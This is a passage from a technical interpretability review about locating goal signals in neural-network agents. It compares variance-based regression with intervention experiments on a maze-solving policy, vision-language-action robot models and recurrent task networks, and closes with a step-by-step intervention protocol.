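The order of learning causes part of the gap. Networks tend to learn simple features before complex ones, and the features they learn first end up with more variance. When the network learned the complex feature first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. Features that are more common in the training data also end up with more variance.

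The other cause is that a network can represent a nonlinear feature in several ways that aren't equivalent. For example, a network can compute "exactly one of two inputs is on" by subtracting a unit for "both are on" from a unit for "at least one is on". It can also add a unit for "only the left is on" to a unit for "only the right is on". The first pair of units has the same values whether only the left or only the right input is on, and the second pair has the same values whether neither or both are on, so neither pair can be computed from the other.

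If all four input combinations are equally common, a column for the feature explains a third of the variance in each of these four units, even though either pair is enough to compute the feature perfectly. A unit that copies a linear feature would have an R² of 1. Allowing for the different ways of representing the hard feature in the regression closed part of the gap. Together with learning order, this accounted for most of the gap. The correction requires knowing every possible representation beforehand, which is rarely practical outside a constructed task.

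Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers and convolutional networks, so a small goal share doesn't show that the goal matters little to an agent. The bias could easily shrink the goal's share, because "red is in view" is close to a linear function of the pixels, while "the door that the instruction refers to" requires combining the words with the scene. But a goal marked by a single symbol in the input might be the easier feature and get the larger share.

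Homomorphic encryption, a much more extreme case, lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces an encrypted result that decrypts to what the ordinary calculation would have given at that step. An agent built this way could compare its position with its target and choose the right move, even though a linear regression on target features would explain almost none of its activity. Such calculations are too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that practical constraints of this kind may push trained networks towards simpler formats. The example therefore shows that such an agent is possible, but is weak evidence about what training usually produces.

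Giving every direction in a layer the same variance wouldn't solve the problem. In the two-feature network, at most two directions can affect the output, so equalizing the variance would make the irrelevant directions look as important as the relevant ones.

Lampinen and colleagues still consider analyses of activations useful. The easy feature did drive one of the network's outputs, so an analysis that detected it had found something the network used. But they caution against treating the result as complete, and recommend combining it with interventions and a thorough description of behaviour. In the two-feature network, for example, a researcher who changed only the strongest signals would notice that one of the outputs hardly responded and know to keep looking.

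### Redirecting a maze agent

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports an early intervention on an agent's target. Langosco and colleagues had trained the agent to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

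About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at pictures of these grids and found 11 channels that were active at the location of the cheese. They didn't use regression, but the same tests would work for units that a variance split picked out.

Their main test replaced the activations in these channels with activations from another maze. If the channels affect behaviour by tracking the cheese, this should often change the agent's choice when the cheese is elsewhere in the other maze, but not when it is in the same place. Across 200 mazes, the most likely action where the agent had to choose between cheese and corner changed in 40% of cases with a different cheese location and 11% with the same one. The 11% is a useful baseline because it includes the effect of anything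 else the channels encode about the maze.

Mini and colleagues also set a single activation, out of 32,768 in that layer, to a large positive value. The agent often headed for the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured this by the average per-step probability of taking the direct path to the chosen square. In 13 × 13 mazes, it was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

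The replacement test is better evidence than the single edit of how the channels normally work, because it uses activations that the network produced in real mazes. For the single edit, Mini and colleagues tuned the value to make the redirection stronger.

Neither test shows that these are goal channels rather than input channels. The cheese is visible, so its location is both a goal feature and an input feature, and an agent that mistakenly saw cheese somewhere would also change course. A variance split could help because the agent ignores the cheese in some mazes. A researcher could check whether the channels respond differently when the agent seeks the cheese and when it heads for the corner.

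### Changing a robot's task

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) tried to separate a robot's goal from its movements in several vision-language-action models. One of these models, π0.5, has a vision-language pathway that processes the images and the instruction, and an "action expert" that generates the movements.

Grant and colleagues looked for directions in the expert's last layer that distinguished four tasks. These directions identified the task with 71.9% accuracy. Of the layer's 1,024 dimensions, they took the 20 that contributed most as the "goal subspace". While the robot performed one task, they replaced the activations in those 20 dimensions with activations from a different task. If the subspace selected the goal, the robot should have switched tasks, or at least stopped completing the original one.

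The robot still completed the original task every time in three of the five pairs of tasks, and 67% of the time in a fourth. Replacing all 1,024 dimensions reduced success from 100% to zero in four of the five pairs. Grant and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the goal's identity is separable from the control of movement within the layer. They don't claim that the subspace controls which goal the robot pursues, because changing it didn't make the robot pursue the other goal.

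Even the claim of separability needs another control. Grant and colleagues don't report what happens when 20 random dimensions are replaced, and replacing any 2% of the layer might have been harmless. They also replaced 15 dimensions chosen for their influence on the direction of movement and got much the same result. If changing those dimensions had little effect on the robot's movements, the edits may have been too small to test what either subspace does.

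They did use a random control when replacing the expert's activations in full. When they replaced the activations in the last two layers with those from another task, the robot followed that task's movements in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. When they used random directions of the same size instead, the robot failed at its task in all 50 episodes, but its movements resembled the other task's no more often than chance. If they had measured only task failure, the two interventions would have looked about equally effective.

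When Grant and colleagues tested this redirection on a physical robot arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during the recording. The arm went to the old position in all 50 trials. The activations evidently specified a movement to a fixed place rather than a goal in the sense of an outcome to bring about. Such a movement belongs with the action features in a variance split.

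The evidence for a goal signal is stronger in the vision-language pathway. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with filler words, then added one direction to the activations at those words' positions. They calculated this direction from the difference between activations with the real instruction and with the filler. The table shows how often π0.5 completed the chosen task.

| Condition | Completed episodes out of 150 |
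|---|---:|
| Real instruction | 139 |
| Filler with the task's direction added | 113 |
| Filler alone | 12 |
| Filler with a random direction of the same size | 6 |
| Filler with another task's direction | 2 |

The edit therefore did much more than disturb the network. But it supplied a missing goal, and Grant and colleagues didn't test whether it could override a competing instruction.

Whether an edit worked also depended on the layer. The task was easier to decode from layer 13 of this pathway (76.4% accuracy) than from the first layer (56.4%), but edits at layers 9 and 13 failed in a pilot, while edits at layers 2 and 5 worked. The layer where a goal is easiest to detect may come after the point where the rest of the network uses it.

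The result can also depend on the form of the edit. In SmolVLA, a smaller model, adding the same direction at every word position failed in all 150 attempts, but adding a separate difference at each position restored the chosen task in 26 of 50. A researcher who had tried only the single direction might have concluded that this pathway doesn't control the goal.

### Why one axis may be too few

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) give the clearest case of strong prediction without an effect on behaviour in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They trained ten recurrent networks, each with 256 units, to report either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus, depending on a cue.

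Saha and colleagues used regression to find the single axis that best predicted each variable from the activations. The R² was 0.77 for motion, 0.76 for colour and over 0.999 for the cue. Removing any one of these axes from the activations at every time step changed accuracy by no more than 0.5%.

The cue is the closest thing to a goal in this task, and the network needs it to do the task. Yet removing the axis that almost perfectly predicts the cue had practically no effect, so an axis that predicts a goal well may not be one the network depends on. One likely reason is that the network receives the cue again as input at every step. Other directions may also contain copies of it.

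Saha and colleagues next trained a linear map to rearrange each network's activations into three blocks. One block had to be sufficient for judging motion and another for judging colour, and the third held everything else. Setting a 15-dimensional motion block to zero reduced accuracy on motion by about 39% and on colour by less than 4%. Setting the colour block to zero mainly reduced accuracy on colour.

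This worked only with a general linear map. Choosing groups of units didn't separate the two judgements, and neither did rotating the axes. The two made-up units from earlier, A = g + 7s and B = s, show why. Silencing A removes the goal (g), but it also removes most of the scene signal (s). A linear map can instead define two new coordinates:

z₁ = A − 7B = g  and  z₂ = B = s

Setting z₁ to zero and converting back gives A = 7s and B = s. This removes the goal and leaves the scene signal intact. A rotation can't do this because the goal and the scene change the two activations along directions that aren't at right angles.

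A sufficiently flexible map might create such a separation in any network. To test this, Saha and colleagues subtracted the larger of the two unintended drops in accuracy from the smaller of the two intended ones. The result averaged 0.261 for the trained maps, 0.0009 for random maps that stretched the activations equally, and 0.010 for maps trained with shuffled answers. The separation therefore depended on how the networks had organised the task.

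The comparison with regression axes is less even, because Saha and colleagues removed only one dimension when they used regression, compared with 15 when they used the other method. Their result shows that removing a single regression axis wasn't enough. Removing a larger subspace found by regression might also have had an effect, so the result doesn't show that regression is a poor way to choose what to change.

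Another of their experiments tested a variance measure more directly. They trained networks on 11 tasks and compared how much each unit's activity varied in two of them, pointing away from a stimulus and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. They then silenced the units that varied mainly in one task. In networks with the softplus activation function, this impaired the tasks selectively, with a score of 0.59 on the same measure. In networks with the tanh function, the score was zero, although a linear map reached 0.47. Single-unit variance was therefore a good guide to what the softplus networks used, but no guide to what the tanh networks used.

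### From a split to an intervention

A researcher can combine a variance split with interventions as follows:

1. Use one set of episodes to pick out the units with the most goal-unique variance, and the directions along which a layer's activations change with the goal. Include some units with small goal shares, since the network may depend on those too.
2. Write down how the agent should behave after each change, and what should stay the same.
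3. Make the changes in new episodes, keeping the activations within their normal range. Where possible, copy them from an episode with the same scene and a different goal.
4. Repeat the test with random directions of the same size, in the same layers and with the same number of dimensions. Also copy activations from episodes with the same goal, to measure how much the copying itself disrupts behaviour.
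5. Count how often the agent does what the new goal predicts, separately from how often it fails.

In a crossed design, the direction for changing the goal is the difference between the layer's average activations for the two goals across the same scenes. This direction is usually a better choice than a probe's weights. Suppose g and s are both 1, so that A is 8 and B is 1. Changing the goal to −1 along this direction lowers A to 6 and leaves B at 1, which are the values the network would produce with that goal. The smallest change along the probe's weights that brings the probe's output to −1 lowers A to 7.96 and raises B to 1.28, a value that B never has.

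The number of random directions limits how strong the statistical evidence can be. If the chosen direction has a larger effect than all 19 random directions, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. With 99 random directions, it could be as low as 0.01.

The prediction in step 2 has to distinguish a change of goal from a change in what the agent perceives. Suppose red and blue doors are both in view. Changing a unit that encodes the red door's position should redirect an agent seeking red, but have little effect on one seeking blue. Changing the goal from red to blue should send the agent to the blue door, wherever that door is. Moving the door after recording the activations also tests whether the agent goes to the door's old position, as the robot arm did when it failed to follow the object.

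Each unit or direction has four possible outcomes. "Effect" here means that behaviour changes as predicted clearly more often than with random directions.

| Goal share | Effect on behaviour | What the result supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Yes | The network uses this goal signal. | Other units may also contribute. |
| Large | No | The activity follows the goal, but the behaviour tested doesn't depend on this signal alone. | There may be copies elsewhere, or the edit may be too weak. |
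| Small | Yes | Behaviour depends on this activity despite its small goal share. | It may be a weak goal signal or an input that guides the agent. |
| Small | No | There is no evidence that the network uses a goal signal here. | The goal may be elsewhere, or in a form that the features don't capture. |

When changing a unit or direction with a large share has no effect, the next step is to change several together. Suppose ten units all copy the goal and the next layer acts on the sign of their sum. Silencing any one of them leaves the sign unchanged, but silencing all ten removes the goal from the sum.

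If goals explain only a small share of a unit's variance but intervening on the unit still has an effect, researchers need better features as well as further interventions. If the unit responds to a combination of goal and scene, adding columns for those combinations should raise the variance the model explains. If the unit only tracks an object in view, its effect should depend on whether the agent is seeking that object.

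Interventions can also miss part of what the network does. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually choose what to change with tools such as regression, so they never test features that the regression misses. A strong edit can also overwhelm other signals that normally contribute, which makes one mechanism look like the only one. A partial check is to remove all the known goal signals at once and give the agent targets in new mazes. If it still reaches them more often than it would without information about its goal, the network must have another goal signal that the researchers haven't found.
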